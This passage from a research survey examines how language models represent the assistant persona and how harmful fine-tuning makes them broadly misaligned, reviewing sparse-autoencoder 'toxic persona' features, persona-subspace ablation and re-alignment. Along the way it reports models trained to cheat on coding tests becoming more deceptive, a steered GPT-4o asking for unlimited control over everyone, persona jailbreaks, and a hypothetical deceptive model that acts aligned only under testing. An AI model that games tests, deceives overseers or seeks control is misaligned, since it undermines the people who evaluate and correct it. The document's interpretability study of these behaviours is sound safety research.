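The original axis came from English conversations. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted a separate axis from Qwen3-32B for each of 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743. The similarity between axes from two independent English runs was 0.969.

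Noise lowers the cosine between any two estimated directions, but it explains little of the gap for Swahili. The directions from two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886. Dividing the measured similarity by √(0.886 × 0.969), a standard correction for noise, raises it only from 0.378 to about 0.41.

The similarity was higher for languages with more text on the web. It averaged 0.85 for high-resource languages, 0.78 for medium-resource ones and 0.58 for low-resource ones. Chinese was an exception. Its similarity was only 0.62, even though it is a high-resource language and Qwen's developer is Chinese. The default assistant was also further from the role-playing characters in Chinese than in any other language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant may include an element of rule-following that the English one lacks, but they didn't test this.

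Some of the difference could come from the role-playing end of the axis. The model fully took on its role in 82% of answers in high-resource languages but only 38% in low-resource ones. Yoo and colleagues found the same trend in the default assistant's activations alone, which involve no role-play, but those activations also contain information about the language that the subtraction would have mostly removed.

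In all 30 non-English languages, the assistant's average default activation was below the English capping threshold, so applying the English cap would alter its ordinary answers. In a jailbreak test in nine languages, steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis produced harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis. The difference was small but consistent across steering strengths.

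Yoo and colleagues read their results as evidence of a partly shared assistant representation. This weakens the idea of one central identity at one fixed direction, but it doesn't show that the model has 31 different assistants, because the same character could have a different internal representation in each language. Even then, a misaligned trait could be tied to the assistant in English but not in Swahili, so a test of integration needs to measure the trait and the assistant in the same language.

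### A surface persona and an internalized self

The Assistant Axis may measure only which role the model is playing, not anything more permanent. *On the functional self of LLMs* (2025), a research agenda posted on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes a model's personas from its functional self. In its terms, a persona is a role that a model can take on or put down, and the default assistant is one. A functional self is a persistent cluster of values, preferences, outlooks, behavioral tendencies and perhaps goals that the model has deeply internalized. The term implies nothing about consciousness.

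The author considers three possibilities. The model may have fully internalized the assistant, so that persona and self are the same. It may have a self that differs at least partly from the assistant. Or it may have no consistent self, only personas, with the assistant as the default.

A link between a misaligned trait and the Assistant Axis would be strong evidence of integration if the assistant persona and the model's self are the same. If they differ, the trait could belong to the self while the persona hides it. In the comments on *On the functional self of LLMs*, the author gives the extreme case of a deceptive model that always behaves as the assistant in tests but hasn't internalized the assistant's values. One commenter objected that developers never fully specify the assistant, so values that look like a separate self might just be how a particular model fills the gaps.

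The agenda also proposes measuring how much fine-tuning it takes to remove a trait, on the hypothesis that the traits hardest to remove are central to the model's identity. This measurement could help distinguish a self from a persona, although a trait might also be hard to remove because many parts of the network contribute to it.

There is some evidence that the assistant persists when a model plays another role. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-3-4B with sparse autoencoders, which break each activation into a few active features from a large learned set. They compared the default assistant with four assigned personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories the model wrote.

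The four personas kept many of the assistant's features. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and every persona. A feature for being an AI or language model was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the persona. In stories, most features for the assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of samples. So a low reading on the Assistant Axis may mean that the model has added a role on top of the assistant rather than replaced it.

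But the personas were replying to an emotional user, while the stories had no such conversation. Features for comforting someone or offering help might reflect replying to that user rather than the assistant's identity. The feature for being an AI is harder to explain this way. Danilov and colleagues leave open whether the personas are altered versions of the assistant or distinct speakers that share some of its mechanisms.

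### Candidate directions for a self

Other researchers have looked for a self-representation without starting from role-play. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, asked a model whether it had written a given text. On three of four datasets, the chat model assigned a higher probability of authorship to its own text than to human text in 57% to 66% of comparisons. The base model performed at chance.

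They then took the model's activations when it correctly recognized its own text and subtracted its activations when it correctly recognized human text. They also removed components linked to simple answer words such as "yes", "A" and "me". Steering with the resulting vector at the middle layers could make the model claim or deny authorship of almost any text. In one example, it claimed to have written a news report about election lawsuits. Removing the vector lowered the model's authorship claims from about 50% to under 30% and did not affect its answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions. This is good evidence that the model uses the vector to judge authorship.

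Ackerman and Panickssery link the vector to a concept of "self" because it also changed how the model described itself in open-ended answers. More narrowly, the vector may represent the style of a chat assistant. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other end were unpleasant or technical. When the researchers made all texts the same length, the model also largely lost its ability to tell its own writing from that of other chat models. The vector may therefore separate assistant-like text from other text without identifying this particular model.

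*When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) derived a direction for self-referential processing from Llama 3.1's activations on the word "glint". In one condition the model used the word while describing its own processing, and in the other while describing light on a lake. The activations were very similar within each condition (cosines of 0.96 and 0.97) but much less so between them (0.53). The direction is the difference between the two conditions' average activations.

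Steering with this direction increased introspective language by 0.59 standard deviations. Its cosine with the refusal direction was only 0.06, so it avoids one of the overlaps that complicate work with persona vectors. But the direction may represent subject matter rather than self-reference, because writing about one's own processing and writing about a lake differ in both. The wording of the prompt had about twice as large an effect as steering. When Dadfar told the model that it was only statistical pattern-matching, its introspective language fell by 1.17 standard deviations.

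Formatting alone can change how a model describes itself. Chat models normally receive a conversation in a chat template, a fixed format that marks whose turn it is. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight small chat models about themselves with and without the template. Removing the template lowered the share of answers containing a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI" from 53% to 36% and raised the share describing feelings or experiences from 1% to 15%, although the weights were the same.

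Maczan also found a direction for disclaimers in three of the models. Adding it without the template raised disclaimers to at least the level the template produced. The control was weak in Qwen, where a random vector lowered disclaimers by 25 percentage points, while subtracting the disclaimer direction lowered them by only 10. Even so, the template's effect appeared in all eight models. A direction extracted from a model's statements about itself could therefore partly reflect a way of speaking that the template triggers. Developers can also train a model's self-description directly, which makes such statements even harder to interpret.

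### The model, the assistant or the next speaker

Researchers usually read activations just before or during the assistant's reply, so a direction that seems to represent the model itself might instead represent whoever speaks next. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) ran into this problem in *The Pain Axis* with a direction that separates painful situations from related ones, such as frightening or sad ones. In 25 open models, the projection onto this direction rose when a user insulted or threatened the model and fell when the user described their own suffering, so the direction seemed to represent harm to the model itself.

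To test that reading, they swapped the two speakers' lines, so the assistant delivered the insults and the user was about to reply. In another test, they used neutral speaker labels and introduced the next speaker as a character, such as Marie Curie or a talking teapot. Finally, they presented the lines as dialogue from a book the user was writing. The table shows average projections on the pain direction, in standard deviations from the average for all scenarios in the same test.

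| Setting | Harm aimed at whoever replies next | Suffering of the other speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, assistant replies next | +0.45 | −0.62 |
| Lines swapped, user replies next | +0.46 | −0.52 |
| Marie Curie replies next | +0.58 | −0.67 |
| Talking teapot replies next | +0.59 | −0.68 |
| Dialogue from a book | +0.24 | −0.30 |

The pattern barely changed when the user or a teapot was due to speak. It weakened when the model was neither the target of the harm nor the next speaker. This is consistent with the pattern representing whoever replies next, but it could also represent the model's own self. A prompt that calls the model a teapot may not change how the model represents itself, and Tagliabue and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had fully taken on the characters. They state that their results don't distinguish between the network itself, the assistant persona,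 an assigned character and the next speaker.

Tests of integration face the same ambiguity. If a misaligned trait and a supposed self direction are both active whenever the assistant replies, they may be linked only because both depend on whose turn it is. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models to have new identities, which should be more robust than prompting. Researchers could then compare models with different identities in the same conversations. A direction should differ between these models if it represents identity, but stay the same if it represents the next speaker.

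## Misaligned-persona features in GPT-4o

To get a persona vector or the Assistant Axis, researchers must decide in advance what to contrast, such as evil answers with helpful ones. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns directions from a model's activations without a predefined contrast. Researchers can then check which of these directions the model's activations shifted along when it became misaligned, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

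### Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation h as a weighted sum of learned directions:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, called a feature, and each f is its strength on the current token. The autoencoder learns to match the activation as closely as possible while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. OpenAI's version had 2.1 million features, of which at most 64 could be active on any one token. Researchers find out what a feature represents mainly by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

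Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model because they expected the representations behind emergent misalignment to form during pretraining. The method can therefore show that fine-tuning strengthened or weakened an existing feature, but the autoencoder would have no feature for an entirely new representation of a misaligned assistant that fine-tuning created.

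The researchers ran GPT-4o on the same 44 prompts before and after harmful fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose. The ranking combined results from nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously bad advice and one on insecure code. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment without making too many answers incoherent.

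### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues named the feature that caused the most misalignment "toxic persona". It had the tenth-largest rise in activity. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. The examples in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) include German servicemen in the Second World War joking about firing on a crowd, and a fan-fiction character plotting to force someone into marriage.

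In conversations with the finished GPT-4o, the feature was most active on jailbreaks, especially those that ask the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activity distinguished these persona jailbreaks from ordinary requests with a score of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the other nine features involve sarcasm or fiction, such as satirical bad advice and scathing reviews.

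Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain. When a user offered to grant it one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the feature made misaligned models less misaligned. According to OpenAI, this removed almost all the misalignment caused by insecure code, but not all the misalignment caused by bad legal advice.

Adding the feature also made the original GPT-4o better at predicting the bad-advice training answers and worse at predicting almost all the good-advice ones. Strengthening the feature therefore directly reduces the loss during fine-tuning on bad advice. Preventative steering relies on the same effect by adding a persona vector during training.

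No single persona feature accounts for all the misbehavior, however. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehavior quite matched the pattern produced by steering with any one feature.

Similar features exist in smaller open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play in four models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one jailbreak-persona feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Only about a fifth of the features selected for their meaning caused misalignment, but randomly chosen features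 almost never did.

In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), Arditi and Chen removed ten such features from misaligned Llama and Qwen models. Misalignment fell substantially but not to zero, so these features explain only part of it.

Ranking features by how much they change can also miss important causes. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) instead estimated how much each feature contributed to a particular answer. They took a model trained on bad health advice and compared 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts. This method found more features that could steer misalignment than ranking by change did.

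The top feature represented provocative, extreme language, and steering with it raised misalignment by 53 percentage points. The same feature was also the top one in a separate study of a model that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. Some of what looks like an evil character may therefore be a more general tendency to make extreme statements.

### Use as an early warning

The toxic persona feature can rise before standard tests detect misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data, the feature rose substantially with only 5% bad examples, though the model gave no misaligned answers on the 44 test prompts. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

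The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests, so the higher activation wasn't simply a false positive.

Wang and colleagues already knew what misbehavior to look for when they selected the feature. In a more realistic test, they ranked features using the fine-tuning data but not the test prompts. The toxic persona feature came 58th, high enough that an investigator reading the top 100 would find it. They didn't test whether an investigator who had no test for the misbehavior could tell which of those 100 features cause it.

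Such features can also rise after training on good data. Arditi and Chen were surprised by how much the misalignment features in Llama rose after training on good medical advice, although they rose more after bad advice. As with persona vectors, using these features as an alarm requires a benign training run for comparison.

### The features that weaken

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examines the features that became less active after training on bad advice. It lists the ten that, when strengthened, best re-aligned misaligned models. Five involve explanations or advice, and two mark answers in question-and-answer text. The other three involve sad news, official announcements and formal documents.

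Strengthening the feature that had weakened most worked best, bringing misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. OpenAI calls this the "assistant persona" feature because it is most active on the marker that opens each assistant message. It is also more active when the model answers a question as the assistant than when it answers as the user. In web text, it is most active on instructions and explanations written in a tone like ChatGPT's.

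Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, but subtracting helpful features often had little effect. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned personas as actively causing misalignment and the helpful features as protecting against it.

Vetter and colleagues found that features for refusal, safety, empathy and assistant identity weakened in the open models. The table shows the effect of strengthening one weakened feature in each of three models trained on bad medical advice.

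| Model | Strengthened feature | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Assistant role-claims | 22.92% | 1.67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety consent warning | 20.74% | 2.50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite uncertainty markers | 27.50% | 1.25% |

A feature for polite uncertainty worked about as well in Gemma as a feature for claiming to be an assistant did in Llama. The assistant feature's success therefore doesn't by itself show that identity protects the model. The feature may work by making the model more careful or its tone more neutral.

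### Has another character replaced the assistant?

These results have two possible explanations. A misaligned character may have replaced the assistant, in which case the misaligned traits are separate from the assistant's identity. Or the assistant may still be present but have taken on misaligned traits, in which case the traits are integrated into its identity.

OpenAI leans toward displacement and speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona suppresses its default one. The retrained o3-mini models that mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning also fit this explanation.

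Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the assistant role. They collected the web documents that most activated three of the misalignment features and fine-tuned models on them. Training on lightly edited versions of these human-written documents caused little misalignment and many incoherent answers. They also fine-tuned Gemma 3 on new questions and answers that a language model wrote based on the same documents. It then gave misaligned answers 10.42% of the time, compared with 3.96% when the questions and answers were based on random documents.

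Training text in the assistant's format may therefore direct the model to a character it has already learned. But the effective examples were also machine-written, so the effect may not come from the format. Even if the model now answers as such a character, that character could have replaced the usual assistant or blended with it.

As with persona vectors, researchers can't tell these possibilities apart using averages, so they would have to measure both the toxic persona and assistant persona features in each answer. If the toxic persona displaces the assistant, the assistant feature should be weak in the misaligned answers and normal in the others. If the assistant has taken on the trait, the assistant feature should remain active in the misaligned answers too.

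OpenAI found that strengthening the assistant feature made the model less misaligned, which weakly favors displacement. If misalignment were part of the assistant, strengthening the assistant should not reduce it. However, the autoencoder learned its features before the harmful fine-tuning, so this feature represents the assistant as it was then. Adding it could suppress a separate character, but it could also return a changed assistant to its earlier state.

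Weakening the assistant feature in a misaligned model would help show whether the misbehavior comes from another character or depends on the assistant. It should continue or increase in the first case and decrease in the second. OpenAI reports weakening the feature only in the original model. The test would work better with a feature for being an AI, because the assistant feature is closely tied to a tone of neutral, practical advice.

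Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning might also damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had GPT-4o and three other models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. Training on secure code raised the rate to 48%, so fine-tuning in general caused much of the change.

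Costa and Vicente also told the original models to play toxic characters. These characters gave low ratings to care and fairness, while the misaligned models still rated both highly. This is evidence that the misaligned models had not simply switched to one of these characters. The toxic persona feature might instead reflect confusion between characters.

The evidence from activations is less clear. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for different characters varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code. At the final layer, the effective number of directions was 10.5% lower than in the original model. Averaged over all layers, however, the difference from the secure-code model was only about half a percentage point.

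### Whether re-alignment removes the trait

Misaligned models can recover quickly with further training. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 insecure coding examples, then on secure code. According to OpenAI, misalignment fell to 0% after 30 steps of training on secure code, or 120 examples. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5% of answers misaligned after 35 steps.

So few examples probably restored the balance between characters the model already had, rather than rebuilding its values from scratch. The toxic persona feature comes from pretraining and was present in the original GPT-4o, so even full re-alignment could at most return it to its original level, not remove it.

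Re-aligning the model with health advice was less effective than re-aligning it with secure code. The toxic persona feature fell but stayed above its original level, and the model was more likely to write insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some forms of misbehavior were still above their original levels after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the broad misalignment, while training on the original subject does more to reverse what the model learned.

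In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) found less complete re-alignment. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong trivia answers, then on correct answers to the same questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71, then fell only to 0.43. The largest model recovered much better, from 0.80 to 0.18. These scores use only the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt, so they can reveal remaining misbehavior that averaging the ten would hide.

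Standard questions can miss misbehavior tied to particular contexts, so training the re-aligned model on bad data again would be a stronger test of removal. If it became misaligned after fewer examples than the original GPT-4o needed, some effect of the first harmful training must have remained. Wang and colleagues don't report such a test. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives another reason to doubt removal, because no edit to its test model's weights after training removed the underlying disposition.

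Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned after it had already learned its assistant character, so their experiments show how easily further training can reverse a recent change to that character. If central traits are the hardest to remove, the quick recovery might suggest that the misaligned trait was never central to the model's identity. But the experiments don't show what would happen if a model had the trait before identity training.

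## Removing and injecting the misaligned persona in Qwen models

OpenAI's steering experiments showed that some features can push GPT-4o toward misbehavior, but not whether fine-tuning has to use them to produce broad misalignment. Two papers from July 2026 tested this in open Qwen2.5 models, where researchers can intervene during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, by the independent researcher Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf, uses a model with 14 billion parameters, and Drake and Eberstadt mainly use one with 32 billion.

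A direction whose activation rises with misalignment might be only a side effect of training. In a necessity test, researchers remove the direction and check whether misalignment still appears. In a sufficiency test, they add the direction to a model with no misalignment and check whether it misbehaves. Both tests need a control with an unrelated direction, because any large disturbance to the activations can change behavior. A direction that passes both tests is a cause of misalignment, though there may be others.

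### One text, two speakers

Persona vectors come from comparing evil answers with good ones, so they mix who is speaking with what is said. Nadaf kept the text the same. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first wrote an answer under a neutral prompt. It then read that answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as a writer who gives dangerously reckless guidance, and once after a prompt describing a careful, helpful writer. For each layer, Nadaf averaged the activations over the answer and subtracted:

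δ = h̄_reckless − h̄_cautious

The answer is the same in both readings, so δ reflects the information about the speaker in the prompts, along with any other effects of their wording.

Nadaf repeated this with 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) and at 24 middle layers, which gave 288 difference vectors per domain. The four perpendicular directions that capture most of these differences span the domain's persona subspace. The overlap between two such subspaces depends on the four angles between them:

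overlap = ¼ (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄)

The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. It averaged 0.513 across the four domains. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space would have an overlap of about 4/5,120, or 0.00078.

But random subspaces are a weak baseline. Nadaf also extracted subspaces for writing style (such as formal or casual) and for topic, and found a cross-domain overlap of 0.801 for style and 0.455 for topic. Most of the persona overlap could therefore come from the method, which seems to find shared directions for many kinds of contrast. Nadaf has better evidence that the persona subspace isn't just a style. The part of it shared across domains overlapped only 0.182 with the shared style subspace and 0.097 with the shared topic subspace.

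The persona subspace existed before any harmful fine-tuning, but the model had already been through post-training, which might have created it. Drake and Eberstadt provide some evidence that it formed earlier. They could read their own persona direction in the 32-billion-parameter base model, with a score of about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance.

### Removing the persona during training

Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice with LoRA and removed the persona subspace at layers 18, 24 and 30 on every training pass:

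h ← h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, so this is ordinary ablation applied to up to four directions at once. Nadaf stopped the removal before testing, so the results show what the model had learned while the subspace was removed.

| Removed during training | Broadly misaligned answers | Bad answers on financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% | 90.2% |
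| Random subspace | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| Persona subspace | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Persona subspace, excluding its overlap with the Assistant Axis | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The last row addresses the problem from the three-dimensional example. The persona subspace had an average cosine of 0.565 with the Assistant Axis, so removing it could have prevented misalignment by disrupting the assistant. Nadaf therefore made the subspace perpendicular to the Assistant Axis and repeated the experiment. Misalignment was still zero, so the effect doesn't depend on the overlap between the two.

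But the removal also prevented the model from learning to give bad financial advice. Nadaf had aimed to reduce that behavior by at most 5 percentage points, but it fell by 90, to zero. A model that hasn't learned the bad advice has nothing to generalize from, so the result doesn't show that the broad misalignment in particular needs the subspace. Nadaf also notes that the removal may have taken away the model's ability to represent any bad character. Nadaf had a separate test of whether a model can still write as a bad character, but didn't run it on this model. The two columns also aren't independent, because both use the same judge's alignment ratings.

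The random control is also imperfect because it probably carries much less of the model's normal activity than the persona subspace does, even though the two have the same number of dimensions.

Drake and Eberstadt prevented some misalignment without losing the narrow behavior by removing a single persona direction while training the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code with LoRA. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction lowered them only to 4.4%. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random control. They ran each version only once.

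Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, had a similar result in Llama-3.1-8B, which is outside the Qwen family. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that could both cause and reduce misalignment, and penalized the model for strengthening them during fine-tuning:

loss = fine-tuning loss + λ × Σ max(0, z − z_original)²

Here z is a feature's strength in the model being trained, z_original is its strength in the original model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A matching penalty stopped the model from weakening features that protect against misalignment. Averaged over six kinds of bad data, a strong penalty reduced broad misalignment by 93% and made the models only about 4% worse at giving the bad answers they were trained on.

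With longer training, misalignment returned despite the penalty on selected features. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence consistent with the model using other features or layers instead. In Nadaf's model, misalignment did not return after a second pass through the data, when only 0.024% of answers were misaligned. Removing a whole subspace may leave the model fewer other ways to become misaligned than penalizing selected features does, but the model also learns less of what it was meant to learn.

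### Removing it after training

Removing the persona from a model that is already misaligned has a smaller effect. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace while such a model was writing its answers, misalignment fell from 27.9% to 17.7%. Removing a random subspace instead gave 28.2%. The fine-tuned model may have other ways to produce the behavior, or removal at this stage may be a weaker intervention.

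Drake and Eberstadt tested a 32-billion-parameter model that had become misaligned after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own persona direction in one band of layers reduced misalignment from about 21% to 10%, while random ablation left it near 22%. Ablating the direction at every layer reduced misalignment to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

These results are more direct evidence about integration than results on prevention, because the models already had the trait. They show that the persona direction contributes to an existing disposition, but it did not account for all of the misbehavior in either model.

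### Adding the persona to an untouched model

For the sufficiency test, Nadaf added the main direction of the persona subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning:

h ← h + αsu

Here u is the direction, s is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α is the dose. A dose of 0.3 moves the activation by 30% of its typical length at each of three layers.

| Dose α | Misaligned answers, persona direction | Misaligned answers, random direction |
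|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 0.0% |

At least 98% of the answers were coherent at these doses, but only 4.7% were at a dose of 0.5. The rates also depend on how Nadaf counted the answers. He got 45.4% by giving each group of related questions equal weight and excluding answers close to the training subject. Counting every answer equally and excluding none gives 58.3%.

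Misalignment rose with the dose and stayed flat in the control, which is good evidence that the direction can cause broad misalignment. But the highest dose produced more misalignment than the fine-tuning did, so the experiment doesn't establish that fine-tuning works by moving activations in the same way.

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether a persona direction from one fine-tuned model works in another. They added the direction to a model that shared only its pretraining with the source. Misaligned answers averaged 2.83%, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. The effect was small but appeared on all eight test questions. The average covers three training runs because a fourth source model gave only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent ones, too few to extract a direction.

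It is less clear which models express the persona when steered along the direction. In one experiment, steering the base model mostly made it incoherent, which Drake and Eberstadt take as evidence that a model needs instruction training to express the persona. In another, with recalibrated steering strengths, the base model became misaligned while two instruction-tuned models resisted. These results are hard to reconcile and leave open whether the assistant character makes the persona easier or harder to express.

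### Editing the weights

A direction has to be removed from the activations every time the model runs. A permanent edit to the weights would be more convenient, and Nadaf tried three such edits.

Nadaf tried to remove a model's misalignment without removing its ability to portray a bad character. He extracted a direction for a misaligned assistant and another for quoting a villain while remaining a helpful assistant. Almost 99% of the first direction remained after subtracting its overlap with the second, so the two looked nearly separate. But editing out what remained reduced the model's ability to portray a bad character at least as much as its preference for misaligned answers. The difference between the two effects was too uncertain to show that the edit affected one more than the other. Directions that look separate may therefore not be separable in practice.

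Another edit removed the persona component from the weight changes that had made three published models misaligned. This component made up only about 0.3% of the total change, and removing it did not reduce misalignment.

In the third edit, Nadaf stopped six of the original model's weight matrices from writing into the persona subspace. Injecting the persona direction still made the model favor misaligned answers, starting at the same dose as before, 0.15, and the effect then rose about 21% faster with dose. When Nadaf extracted the persona again, about 97% of it lay in the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.

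Nadaf describes the persona as having "re-formed", but the model had no further training, so its weights did not change after the edit. The edit covered only three of the model's 48 layers, so the other layers could still write into the subspace. An edit can also easily fail the injection test, because the test adds the direction straight to the activations and bypasses the weights that can no longer produce it. The result shows that later layers still respond to the persona, but not whether the edited model would become misaligned if trained on bad data.

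All three edits relied on the assumption that the directions found in activations are also the ones to change in the weights, which looks doubtful. In a separate experiment, Nadaf prevented the weights from changing along the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning, and 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Fine-tuning can presumably change the weights in other ways that later layers turn into movement along the persona subspace.

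Nadaf then looked for the directions that fine-tuning does change, and found eight shared by the weight changes of the three published models. In a new fine-tuned model, 17.1% of the weight change was in these directions, compared with the 0.16% expected by chance. Blocking them during training reduced misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9% and made the model much less able to portray a bad character. Nobody has tried editing these directions after training, so the failed edits don't show that the trait can't be removed.

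### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The same training data can have opposite effects on the persona, depending on the fine-tuning method. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code, using LoRA at several ranks and full fine-tuning. A higher LoRA rank allows more complex changes to the weights, and full fine-tuning can change every weight freely. The researchers extracted a persona direction from misaligned and aligned answers and measured its cosine similarity with the shift that fine-tuning caused.

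| Training method | Misaligned answers | Cosine of the shift with the persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank change is too limited to build a dedicated mechanism for writing insecure code, so training strengthens a persona the model already has. Full fine-tuning, they suggest, is flexible enough to learn the narrow task directly. In support, they found almost no broad misalignment at any checkpoint during full fine-tuning, even as the model learned to write insecure code.

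The results for individual ranks come from one run each, but the contrast between rank-32 LoRA and full fine-tuning held across repeated runs. Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the model away from the persona nearly as much, on average, as training on insecure code did (cosines of −0.065 and −0.073). The negative cosine is therefore an effect of full fine-tuning in general, not of the harmful data.

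Full fine-tuning does not prevent misalignment from other data either. The same model gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. OpenAI also made GPT-4o misaligned in its experiments by fully fine-tuning it on insecure code.

Model size and family matter too. In Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, LoRA training on insecure code caused misalignment in no more than about 2% of answers at any rank. Drake and Eberstadt also tried Gemma-2-27B, which learned to write about twice as much insecure code as its control but became only slightly more misaligned (1.7% compared with 0.5%). Vetter and colleagues found features that cause misalignment in Gemma and Llama, so the idea of a causal persona isn't limited to Qwen, though the pattern in the table might be.

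Developers may use different methods for identity training and for other fine-tuning. A test of integration would have to keep the method fixed, or the effect of a different method could look like a change in how closely the trait is tied to the assistant.

### Losing alignment without gaining the persona

Fine-tuning might cause misalignment by eroding what post-training taught or by amplifying a misaligned persona. The two can look the same in a model's answers. To separate them, Drake and Eberstadt defined an alignment axis as the average activation of the instruction-tuned model minus that of its base model. They treat movement backward along this axis as erosion and movement toward the persona direction as amplification. The alignment axis and the persona direction are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude.

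The instruction-tuned model was fine-tuned on secure or insecure code, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. All four resulting versions had moved back toward the base model, with cosines between −0.75 and −0.80. Only LoRA on insecure code also moved the model toward the persona, and only that version became broadly misaligned. Moving back toward the base model was therefore not enough alone to cause misalignment here.

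The alignment axis contains everything post-training changed, including chat format and instruction following as well as values. Drake and Eberstadt trained on plain text without chat markers, which alone could have moved the models toward the base model. A drop along the Assistant Axis after harmful fine-tuning could also be a general effect of fine-tuning rather than a sign that the model has adopted another character, so it too should be compared with a benign fine-tuning run.

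### One persona or several

Nadaf's results partly support the idea that every harmful dataset strengthens the same persona, which would let researchers look for one direction in any model. The average activation shifts in models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice were closely aligned, with a sharing score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* examined attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, in three fine-tuned versions of a smaller Qwen model. Three of the five heads that contributed most to the misalignment direction were the same in every version.

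Other measurements suggest less overlap. Drake and Eberstadt whitened the activations, which rescales the space so that all directions vary equally. This lowered the cosine between the personas from financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest cosine among the six pairs was 0.27, between insecure code and medical advice. For comparison, directions from repeated runs on insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84.

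The format of the data also affects the direction. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code without changing its meaning. In Qwen2.5-32B, the direction from the code version had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the direction from the original advice. Datasets that all consist of a user asking for advice may therefore appear to share more of a persona than they do.

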